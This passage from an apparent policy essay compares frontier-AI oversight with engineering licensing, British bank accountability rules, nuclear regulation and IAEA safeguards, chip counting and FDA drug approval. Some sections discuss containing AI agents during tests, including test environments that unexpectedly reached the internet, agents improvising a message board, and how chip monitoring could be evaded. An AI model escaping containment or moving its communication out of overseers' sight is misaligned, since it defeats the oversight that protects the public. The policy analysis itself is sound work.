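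The signature would mean less than it does on a bridge, because nobody can calculate everything a frontier model might do in the way that a second engineer can check the calculations for a steel beam. Mittelstadt adds that no single person may fully understand an AI system, and that investigators can rarely trace a fault to one team member. So the signatory could honestly certify only that the company had done the required tests and reported the results accurately. This certification would still be useful, because an engineer who would lose her licence for hiding a bad result has a reason to resist a manager who wants it hidden.

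Mittelstadt recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build face recognition for the police. But he warns that professional codes can direct blame towards unethical individuals and away from the companies that employ them.

### What licences cost and what they improve

About one in five American workers holds an occupational licence, but states often differ on which jobs require one. For example, dental assistants need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin, and opticians need one in Texas but not in Louisiana. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, use these differences to estimate the effects of licensing.

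They use census survey data from 2015 onwards to calculate the share of workers with a licence for each occupation in each state. They then ask whether opticians, for instance, earn more in states where an unusually high share of them hold licences, after allowing for what opticians earn nationally and what workers in those states earn generally. The method assumes that the remaining differences in licensing are arbitrary. If states tended to license occupations that were already growing or shrinking for other reasons, the estimates would be wrong.

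Licensing every worker in an occupation, rather than none, raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts employment by 29%. A state that would otherwise have 100 opticians would have about 71. Because each would work slightly longer, together they would supply as many hours as 73 would without licensing.

Customers value the licensed service more, and Kleiner and Soltas estimate that this offsets about 80% of the price increase. Although people often accuse licensed trades of enriching themselves, workers do worse than customers, because their higher wages make up for only about 60% of the cost of the extra training. Overall, licensing reduces the value that workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12%, and workers bear roughly 70% of the loss. Existing workers may still support a licence if the rules require the training only for newcomers.

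These figures are for occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas say their main results are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, who need a licence everywhere. When they extend the trend to such occupations, licensing appears beneficial. Their model also leaves out harm to third parties, such as a passer-by hit by falling scaffolding. Most of the worry about frontier AI concerns harm of this kind, so the study is better evidence of the drawbacks of an AI licence than of whether it would be worthwhile.

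Evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. In the most encouraging study, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that American laws requiring midwives to hold licences, introduced between 1900 and 1940, cut deaths among mothers by 7% to 8%. For home repairs, however, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) found in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* that customers on a large website cared more about reviews than licences. An earlier version of the paper found that stricter licensing went with higher prices and no improvement in satisfaction.

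The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 entries on how licensing affects quality. Five found an improvement, three a decline, 12 no effect and nine mixed results. The institute campaigns against licensing and published some of the studies itself. Most entries measure what the customer received, such as test scores or complaints, and the one on airline pilots measures flight delays. A study of Uber drivers comes closer to measuring public safety. It used data on how people drove and found no consistent sign that licensed drivers were safer, according to CLEAR's *Research*.

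Licensing midwives probably saved lives because people already knew how to make births safer and could teach it. It is much less clear whether anyone could teach AI engineers to make a frontier model safe. For this reason, Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has written about software malpractice, is sceptical of professional standards for AI engineers. Sharma replies that immature fields most need a profession to force them to develop standards. She is right that a board could make companies share what they know, but it couldn't make them able to test for a danger that nobody has yet learned to measure.

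### An exam with 81 candidates

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and its board asked two professional societies, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), to help design an exam. The ACM's council replied in May 1999 that licensing was "premature" and wouldn't make software more reliable, and in June 2000 it withdrew from the joint committee working on the subject. According to its account in Communications of the ACM, the council thought the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce dependable software, and that the field knew too little to promise that.

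Knight and Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on licensing, had more practical objections. Candidates would have to pass a general engineering exam that covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Lawsuits from failed candidates had forced the examiners to use only multiple-choice questions, which test judgement about safety poorly. Updating an exam took about three years, and most licences lasted for life. The task force also feared that malpractice suits would let juries and insurers decide what counted as good engineering.

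Four years after the Texas decision, two professors at Rice University in Houston who had opposed the licence from the start reported that it had had "practically no effect". They wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that no student had asked them about it and that its only result at Rice was that they renamed their "software engineering" course "software construction".

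Supporters of licensing software engineers kept trying. The Texas board and three engineering bodies developed a specialist exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), and candidates first sat it in 2013. Over five sittings, 81 people took it. NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, dropped it after April 2019.

The lack of candidates is weak evidence against a compulsory licence. Nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company from licensing, and companies write almost all safety-critical software, so the engineers who write it rarely need a licence and have little reason to take the exam. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had licences but only 10% of electrical engineers did, largely because state agencies want a licensed engineer's approval on plans for roads and buildings. An AI licence would likewise matter only if the government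 refused to accept a developer's safety evidence without a licensed person's signature, or removed the exemption for company staff.

A new federal board could drop thermodynamics from the licensing exam, but it would still struggle to keep the exam current. A common curriculum might also give engineers at every company the same blind spots.

### Making named executives answer for named risks

British bank regulation offers a narrower version of the idea. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, regulators must approve a person before she takes a top job at a bank. The bank gives the regulators a written statement of her responsibilities and a map of how responsibilities are divided across its management.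 If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine or ban her, but only if they prove that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to put the burden of proof on executives, but dropped the plan in 2016. The bank itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking well enough. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing firm about internet access was a similar failure. If someone at Anthropic had been personally responsible for what models could reach during tests, she would have had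 a strong reason to check the connection herself.

At a frontier developer, one executive might be responsible for guarding the weights, another for containing agents during tests and a third for the decision to release a model. The chief executive would be responsible for any gaps between their roles. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, and under this system a regulator would have asked whose job it was to pass them on. The regulator could have asked this without an agreed science of AI safety, because it is easier to judge whether a manager acted on a warning than whether a model is safe.

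The regime has weaknesses. Regulators have penalised few people under it, and Abarca's case took five years. A fine of £81,620 would hardly deter a senior AI executive, although a ban from the industry might. Managers may also collect paperwork to protect themselves instead of reducing the risk. In a survey that one of the regulators published in 2020, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have good reason to give their regulator favourable answers.

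Recent proposals for AI staff are mostly about vetting. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an American standards body that would encourage frontier developers to adopt good practices, including "vetting key personnel", according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for background checks on staff who could access the weights of unreleased models. It also calls for companies to assign responsibility for the most serious risks at every level, which is closer to the British approach. Background checks may catch a thief or a spy, though the anthrax case suggests they will miss some. They don't test engineers' competence or protect those who refuse an order.

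## Nuclear oversight: licensing plants and accounting for material

"A nuclear agency for AI" could refer to any of three bodies with quite different jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American plants, and also licenses each person who operates a reactor's controls. The plants' owners inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. People who call for a nuclear agency for AI usually have the licensing of plants in mind. An AI agency modelled on the NRC would try to prevent accidents at developers, while one modelled on the IAEA would try to catch governments breaking a treaty.

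### The agency that had to promote reactors

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme from the army. In 1954 it gave the AEC two conflicting duties: to help private companies build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from them. Around 1970, engineers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a small model of a reactor, and most of the water escaped through a broken pipe instead of reaching the core. The AEC kept issuing licences under provisional rules. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from its own laboratories said they doubted those rules, and some described pressure to keep quiet.

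Even Alvin Weinberg, who wanted a permanent group of experts to look after nuclear power, lost his job at Oak Ridge in 1973. He later recalled a powerful congressman telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over its regulatory work in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The Commerce Department has a conflict like the AEC's, because it houses CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, and also promotes American AI abroad.

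### How a plant gets its licence

A company that wants to build a reactor bears the burden of showing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it will be safe. The company submits a safety analysis thousands of pages long. It describes the plant, lists what could go wrong, such as a burst pipe or an earthquake, and calculates whether the core would stay cool in each case. The NRC's engineers check the calculations, sometimes with their own computer models, and send back questions. A committee of independent experts also reviews the design. NRC staff assess the plant's effect on the environment, and people who live nearby can challenge the application at a hearing. The NRC's commissioners then decide whether to grant a license.

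Companies used to need one permit to build a plant and another to run it. Since 1989 they have been able to apply for both together, but they must still pass a list of agreed tests before loading fuel. Once the plant is running, the NRC keeps resident inspectors there with access to the whole site, and it can order the plant to shut down.

An AI agency could copy the stages fairly easily by requiring one approval before a large training run and another before release. The safety analysis is harder to copy, because nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from its design. But a developer could write a convincing analysis of the computers it uses to test the model. The developer could list every route from them to the internet, explain what blocks each one and let an inspector try them. Anthropic's faulty test environments might well have failed such an inspection.

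### Did the NRC stop new building?

American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, then ordered no more for about 30 years. Critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975, with some good evidence. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped and part of the core melted. The NRC then demanded changes to plants that were already half built, so contractors tore out finished work while interest mounted on the loans. At Shoreham, on Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on a plant that never went into commercial operation, because local officials refused to take part in the evacuation plan that the NRC required after the accident.

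But orders had collapsed before the NRC could do much. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but it grew far more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973. High interest rates also raised the cost of plants that took a decade to build.

It is also hard to blame licensing for most of the industry's more recent problems. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies have finished only two of them, at Vogtle in Georgia. Licensing those two took about four years, while building them took another 11 or 12, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Owners in South Carolina gave up on another two in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. France has a different regulator, but its newest reactor, at Flamanville, took 17 years to build instead of the planned five.

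The NRC probably made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it wasn't the main reason companies stopped building them. The licence count misses some of its influence, since it leaves out designs that nobody submitted because the review would cost too much. A safety regulator also has little reason to avoid discouraging new reactors, because Congress would investigate its approval of a plant that melted down, but not the harm from coal smoke that an unbuilt reactor would have prevented.

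In 2024 Congress told the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump went much further in 2025 with executive orders that, according to AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rule-making and required shorter deadlines for licences. The NRC also has to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits. AI Now, an advocacy group, objects that both departments have an interest in speeding up AI, which needs enormous amounts of electricity. Trump also dismissed one of the five commissioners in June 2025. He has therefore already reduced the independence that people designing AI oversight might want to copy from the NRC, partly to power data centres.

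### Plant owners who inspect each other

The valve that stuck open in the Three Mile Island accident was of a type that had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators at Davis-Besse realised what was wrong in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to other plants. A presidential commission criticised the industry for failing to learn from such events, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident.

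An INPO team spends two weeks at each plant about every two years. Many of its members work at other plants, so they can recognize a badly run control room. They watch the operators work and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives of all the utilities hear them at a private annual meeting. The industry's insurer also charges less for plants with good grades.

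In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In early 1988 its president sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left. INPO had no legal power to remove them, but the NRC was keeping the plant closed, and other utilities had made clear that they were embarrassed.

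In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times a year. By 2000 it did so less than once a year. INPO deserves some of the credit, though the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. Both organizations failed to notice that acid was eating into the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse. When workers found the hole in 2002, it was about the size of a football, and only about a centimetre of steel lining was holding back the cooling water.

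AI developers would find INPO's methods harder to use. American utilities mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so one could show another how it ran its control room without losing customers to it. They also expected an accident at any plant to turn the public against every utility with a reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from one would see trade secrets at the other. An accident at OpenAI might even send business to Anthropic. Developers could more easily share reports of near misses. If one developer sees its agents improvising a message board, the others could look for the same behaviour without learning how that developer trained its agents.

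### A plan to own everything dangerous

Inspectors from a national agency can't do much about another country's bombs. In March 1946 a committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because a country that legally ran its own uranium plants could always hide some bomb-making among the permitted work. If the authority alone could run such plants, the discovery of any other plant would prove that someone was cheating.

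Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. He added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and abstained when the plan came to a vote in December. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some attribute the plan's failure to growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. China could see a treaty that freezes AI development while American models lead in the same way.

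The idea of an authority that holds the dangerous material or technology itself has survived. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites Baruch's proposed authority as a precedent for an international partnership that would give countries access to advanced AI. The partnership would be a custodian in the strict sense, and it would have to persuade the leading developers' governments to hand over an advantage. The Soviet Union and the United States couldn't agree on such a handover even soon after Hiroshima.

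### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The world settled for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. Much like the US Atomic Energy Commission, it had a duty to promote nuclear energy as well as to check its use. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The five countries that had already tested a bomb made no such promise. The IAEA's system of measuring and inspecting is called safeguards, a word AI developers use for measures that stop a model from helping criminals.

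A country first declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then check the declaration by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking samples. They put seals on containers that should stay shut and leave cameras running between visits. The traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of marks inside, which inspectors photograph beforehand. On a later visit they can remove the seal and compare the marks with the photograph to tell whether someone has replaced it.

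At the end of each period, the inspectors do a sum like a shopkeeper's stock check:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 480 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If inspectors find only 117 kg, somebody may have stolen 3 kg, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. Inspectors can check for a loss of this size fairly easily at an ordinary power station, because they can count whole fuel assemblies. It is much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium. If the plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1% error, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

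Inspectors can reliably detect a theft only if it is much larger than the error in their figures. Suppose the 80 kg error is one standard deviation, and they want a 95% chance of detecting a theft and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The theft would then have to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation, or roughly 260 kg. If they do the calculation every month, the error falls to about 7 kg and the smallest theft they can reliably detect in that month falls to about 22 kg, which is still enough for more than one bomb.

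In 2003 Japan admitted that it couldn't account for 206 kg of the 6.9 tonnes of plutonium that its plant at Tokai had separated since 1977. It later reduced the figure to 59 kg. Much of the missing plutonium had probably gone out with the waste, or had never existed because the original estimates of what the fuel contained were too high. At plants like Tokai, inspectors therefore depend heavily on cameras and seals to show that nobody has removed any plutonium.

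### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear material about twice a year and found it in order. After the Gulf War that year, they discovered that Iraq had spent years on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. One method used huge electromagnets, an approach the Americans had used in the 1940s and then largely abandoned as inefficient. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they had no right to enter. When inspectors tried to stop Iraq from moving the magnets in June 1991, Iraqi guards fired shots over their heads.

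The rules had largely confined inspectors to checking what Iraq declared, and Iraq hadn't declared the programme, so the inspectors' measurements weren't at fault.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country can choose to sign. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cotton swabs to pick up tiny particles. In 2003 they swabbed a workshop in Tehran that Iran had recently refurbished and still found traces of enriched uranium.

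About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but any country can refuse. Iran applied it for a few years, stopped, started again and stopped once more in 2021. As with smallpox, the inspectors depend on governments to let them in.

### What the critics get right

Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium and changes faster. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do, but experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

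She replies that most scholars don't use the comparison as a template. They use it as a precise vocabulary for rivalry between powerful countries, as a warning about what is likely to fail, and as evidence that serious people once considered proposals as radical as Baruch's. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but not to set up an IAEA for AI. Some of the works Hatz reviews are valuable because they explain why copying the IAEA would fail.

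The objections also matter less for domestic licensing, because the NRC already oversees private companies that sell something useful to almost everyone. Hatz finds that scholars who write about domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic, since they can build on proven methods. Delay is a more serious problem, because an NRC review can take four years.

Secrecy has a worse record than either inspection or licensing. A work by the philosopher Toby Ord examines how Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb programme despite its heavy security. Ord concludes that AI developers can't leave safety research until just before they build something dangerous, because close rivals would leave them little time. A custodian relying on secrecy would also have little time before rivals caught up.

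### Counting chips

If inspectors can't count models, they might count the specialised chips that developers use to train them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons this could work. Large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep chips from particular buyers. Computing can also be measured, so rules can specify an amount. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, so inspectors would know where to start counting.

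*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips. Each chip would have a documented history from factory to data centre, sellers would verify who was buying, and the hardware would stop when a training run reached a legal limit. According to the paper, the scheme is modelled partly on the IAEA.

A rough calculation shows how precise the count would have to be. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, or about 1.3 × 10^22 a year. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations within a year would take about 8,000 of them. A register of a million such chips with an error of 1% could leave 10,000 unaccounted for, which is slightly more than one "significant quantity" but far fewer than the ten at the plutonium plant.

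The advantage wouldn't last. Bomb-makers need about as much plutonium as they did in 1945, apart from modest savings through better design, but AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, someone could train an equally capable model with 800 chips after two years and 80 after four. The same 1% error would cover more than 12 significant quantities after two years and 125 after four. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed limit will go out of date and suggest that experts revise it regularly. Revisions would keep the limit current, but inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips.

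Chips are also more like the machines that enrich uranium than like uranium, because they make the dangerous product without becoming part of it. The IAEA can look for enriched uranium after it is made, but a model's weights can leave a data centre over the internet while every chip stays in its rack with its seal unbroken. Hatz notes that even some leading advocates of counting chips say the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Counting chips can therefore help detect somebody training a new model, but it is much less useful against somebody who has stolen or downloaded one.

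Some ways of watching chips already work, according to Ansari. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. Infrared cameras can spot the heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms. The 8,000 chips in the calculation above would draw only about 10 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre.

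A meter inside the chip would be more reliable. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that record how much work it does, but engineers added them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have it. He argues that the meter could be breakable, like the IAEA's seals, as long as inspectors could tell that someone had broken it.

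For now, governments mostly trust what they are told. The European Union and the United States have both based rules on the amount of computing used in training, but Ansari found that neither had an independent way to check the figures developers reported. The location of chips is also uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, the chips reached China despite export controls that had been in force for years. Iraq's example suggests that a government could also report every chip in its public data centres without disclosing a military one.

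### Ro Khanna's agency

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, has called for a US federal AI agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" (Khanna, 2026). He made the proposal on Substack after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. Developers would have to get their containment certified in advance, including kill switches and a requirement that a model get human permission before rewriting itself. Releasing a model without a certificate would be a crime. Khanna also called for compulsory insurance, liability for agents released on the open internet, and whistleblower protection.

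At the end of the month he announced a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes it from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The agency would license the training and deployment of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside each company and report to the agency, much like the NRC's resident inspectors. The agency would also regulate advanced chips. Models that improve themselves would be illegal until federal rules existed and the agency had approved the work.

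Starting with containment is sensible, since inspectors can test it. A licence to train a model is harder to justify by comparison with nuclear plants, because it would need a safety analysis of the model itself. Khanna may also not want the insurance requirement to repeat what happened with nuclear power. Since 1957 American law has capped what nuclear companies can owe after an accident, because insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk, and AI developers could ask for the same limit.

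A rival bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require developers to stop work on models above 10^25 operations until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This would give developers a strong reason to help the department get started, but a president or Senate that wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts empty.

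Republican leaders rejected federal rules of this kind. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. He hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. President Trump said the technology companies would police each other. Johnson is right that Congress is less qualified, but few of the members who created the NRC could have checked a cooling calculation either, and they gave the job to an agency that could hire engineers. Trump's answer is closer to INPO, but INPO has had a regulator with legal powers behind it from the start.

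David Sacks raised a different objection while he was still Trump's AI adviser, saying on The Hugh Hewitt Show that the comparison with nuclear weapons was "highly overstretched" because AI is first of all a consumer technology. This is a reasonable objection to treating every AI model like a bomb, but a weaker one to Khanna's proposal, which is modelled on nuclear power, since electricity is a consumer product too.

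Khanna's party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Standard reported that an executive order already rules out compulsory licences before release.

By December Khanna was also asking for a treaty with China that would pause work on self-improving AI and AI that exceeds human abilities, with "robust verification to ensure Beijing plays by these rules", according to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He admitted Trump was unlikely to agree to a comprehensive treaty soon, and said the world couldn't wait two years. Ansari cites estimates that chips with secure meters won't be common for at least five and a half years. A treaty signed before then would have to rely on billing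 records, power readings, visits to data centres, and each government's willingness to let inspectors into undeclared buildings.

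## Approval before release: drugs, aircraft and AI models

Inspecting Chinese data centres would take a treaty, but the United States could decide alone which models its companies may sell. It already does this for medicines and airliners through pre-release approval, which bars anyone from selling or deploying a product until an authority has judged the evidence on it. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Amodei argues that cars, aircraft and drugs are the best comparison for today's frontier models, though nuclear material may become a better one. He has a point, because approval of a drug or an aircraft covers a design that the maker can copy thousands or millions of times, along with any flaw in it, while a nuclear licence covers a single plant.

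### One painkiller's way to the pharmacy

In the early 1990s, chemists at the drug company Merck wanted an arthritis painkiller that would harm the stomach less than ibuprofen does. They found a compound that blocked an enzyme involved in inflammation but not a similar one that protects the stomach lining. Merck later sold it as Vioxx.

Merck first tested the compound in the laboratory and on animals. In December 1994 it sent the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a plan for trials on people. A company has to wait 30 days after filing before starting a trial, and the FDA can forbid the trial or stop it later.

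Human trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, most of them healthy, take the drug so that doctors can see how the body handles it and what dose is tolerable. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign patients, sometimes thousands of them, to the new drug, an older one or a placebo.

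About 5,000 people had taken Vioxx in trials when Merck applied for approval in November 1998. FDA doctors and statisticians reviewed the data, and a panel of outside experts advised them. The FDA also negotiated the label, which states a drug's uses, dose and warnings. It approved Vioxx in May 1999.

Companies must keep reporting suspected side effects after approval, and some run further trials. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found that those taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA couldn't order a company to change a label at the time, and it didn't reach agreement with Merck on a warning until April 2002. A three-year trial then found that, for every 100 patients treated for a year, 1.5 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against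 0.78 on a dummy pill. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

A risk of that size is hard to see in a short trial. If 1,000 people took Vioxx for three months, you would expect about two events on top of the two or so that would have happened anyway. Similarly, a few weeks of testing a frontier model can miss a rare failure that will turn up repeatedly once millions of people use the model.

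### How the burden of proof moved

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937, a firm in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and sold it as an elixir without testing it. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the bottles only because they were mislabeled, since "elixir" implied alcohol and they contained none.

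Congress responded with a 1938 law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could normally go ahead. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept replying that the evidence was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States.

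Those 17 cases occurred even though the FDA never approved thalidomide for sale as a sedative. Some of the mothers had taken it while abroad, and others had received samples that the American company sent to more than 1,000 doctors as an "investigation". In 1962 Congress passed a second law, which required companies to show, using well-controlled trials, that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to satisfy the FDA before testing a drug on people. The law ended the 60-day rule, so a drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

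Drug reviews became slow. In 1988 AIDS patients and their supporters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Since 1992 companies have paid a fee with each application, now more than $4 million. The FDA spends the money on reviewers and in return agrees to meet target review times. The typical time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. A drug doesn't go on sale automatically if the FDA misses its target, but the targets may still affect reviewers' judgement. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA scientists disputed some of their data.

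An AI agency would need funding on roughly this scale. The federal testing centre, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The FDA collects more than that in fees from three drug applications.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve something harmful or hold back something useful. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the second error in 1973. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the shortfall to it. He found little sign that the missing drugs would have been worse than those that were approved. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10%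 tax on medicines.

Peltzman's count treats every drug alike, whether it cured something new or copied an existing pill. The decline in new drugs had also begun before 1962, and Britain had a similar but less steep decline. More ineffective drugs were on the market than he allowed for: the FDA later reviewed some 3,440 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,050 of them ineffective. Peltzman was probably right that the law kept useful drugs from patients, but his figure for the net cost is doubtful.

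Carpenter's 2010 book on the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, describes a benefit that Peltzman's method would miss. Doctors prescribe a new drug more readily if they trust whoever approved it, so a strict regulator can enlarge the market for good drugs. Carpenter's earlier work found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster for diseases with well-funded patient groups and heavy press coverage than for less well-known diseases.

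The harm from delay is easy to overlook with drugs and reactors, but with AI, delay may be more visible than the mistake of releasing a harmful model. Developers and their investors will object as soon as an agency holds back a model. Harm from a released model may be hard to trace, because a hospital that is hacked often can't tell which model the attacker used. So although critics think the FDA is too strict, an AI agency could end up too lenient.

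As a hypothetical example of how the two errors trade off, suppose developers submit 100 models, 2 of which are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, the agency holds back 11.4 models, of which 1.6 are dangerous, and misses 0.4 dangerous ones. In the second row, only the number of dangerous models changes.

| Dangerous models in 100 | Rightly held back | Wrongly held back | Dangerous but released |
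|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

In the first row, only about one in seven of the held models is dangerous, so a developer whose model fails the test can truthfully say it is probably safe. The agency delays 9.8 safe models for every 1.6 dangerous ones it stops, so the test is still worth using if releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as delaying a safe one. Most people would accept those delays if each lasted a month and the danger was an attack on hospitals.

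With 20 dangerous models, two thirds of the models the agency holds back are dangerous, and it could justify the test even if a wrongful delay did as much harm as a wrongful release. But the test also lets through ten times as many dangerous models, so it becomes less safe to rely on as more models become dangerous, even though it is easier to justify.

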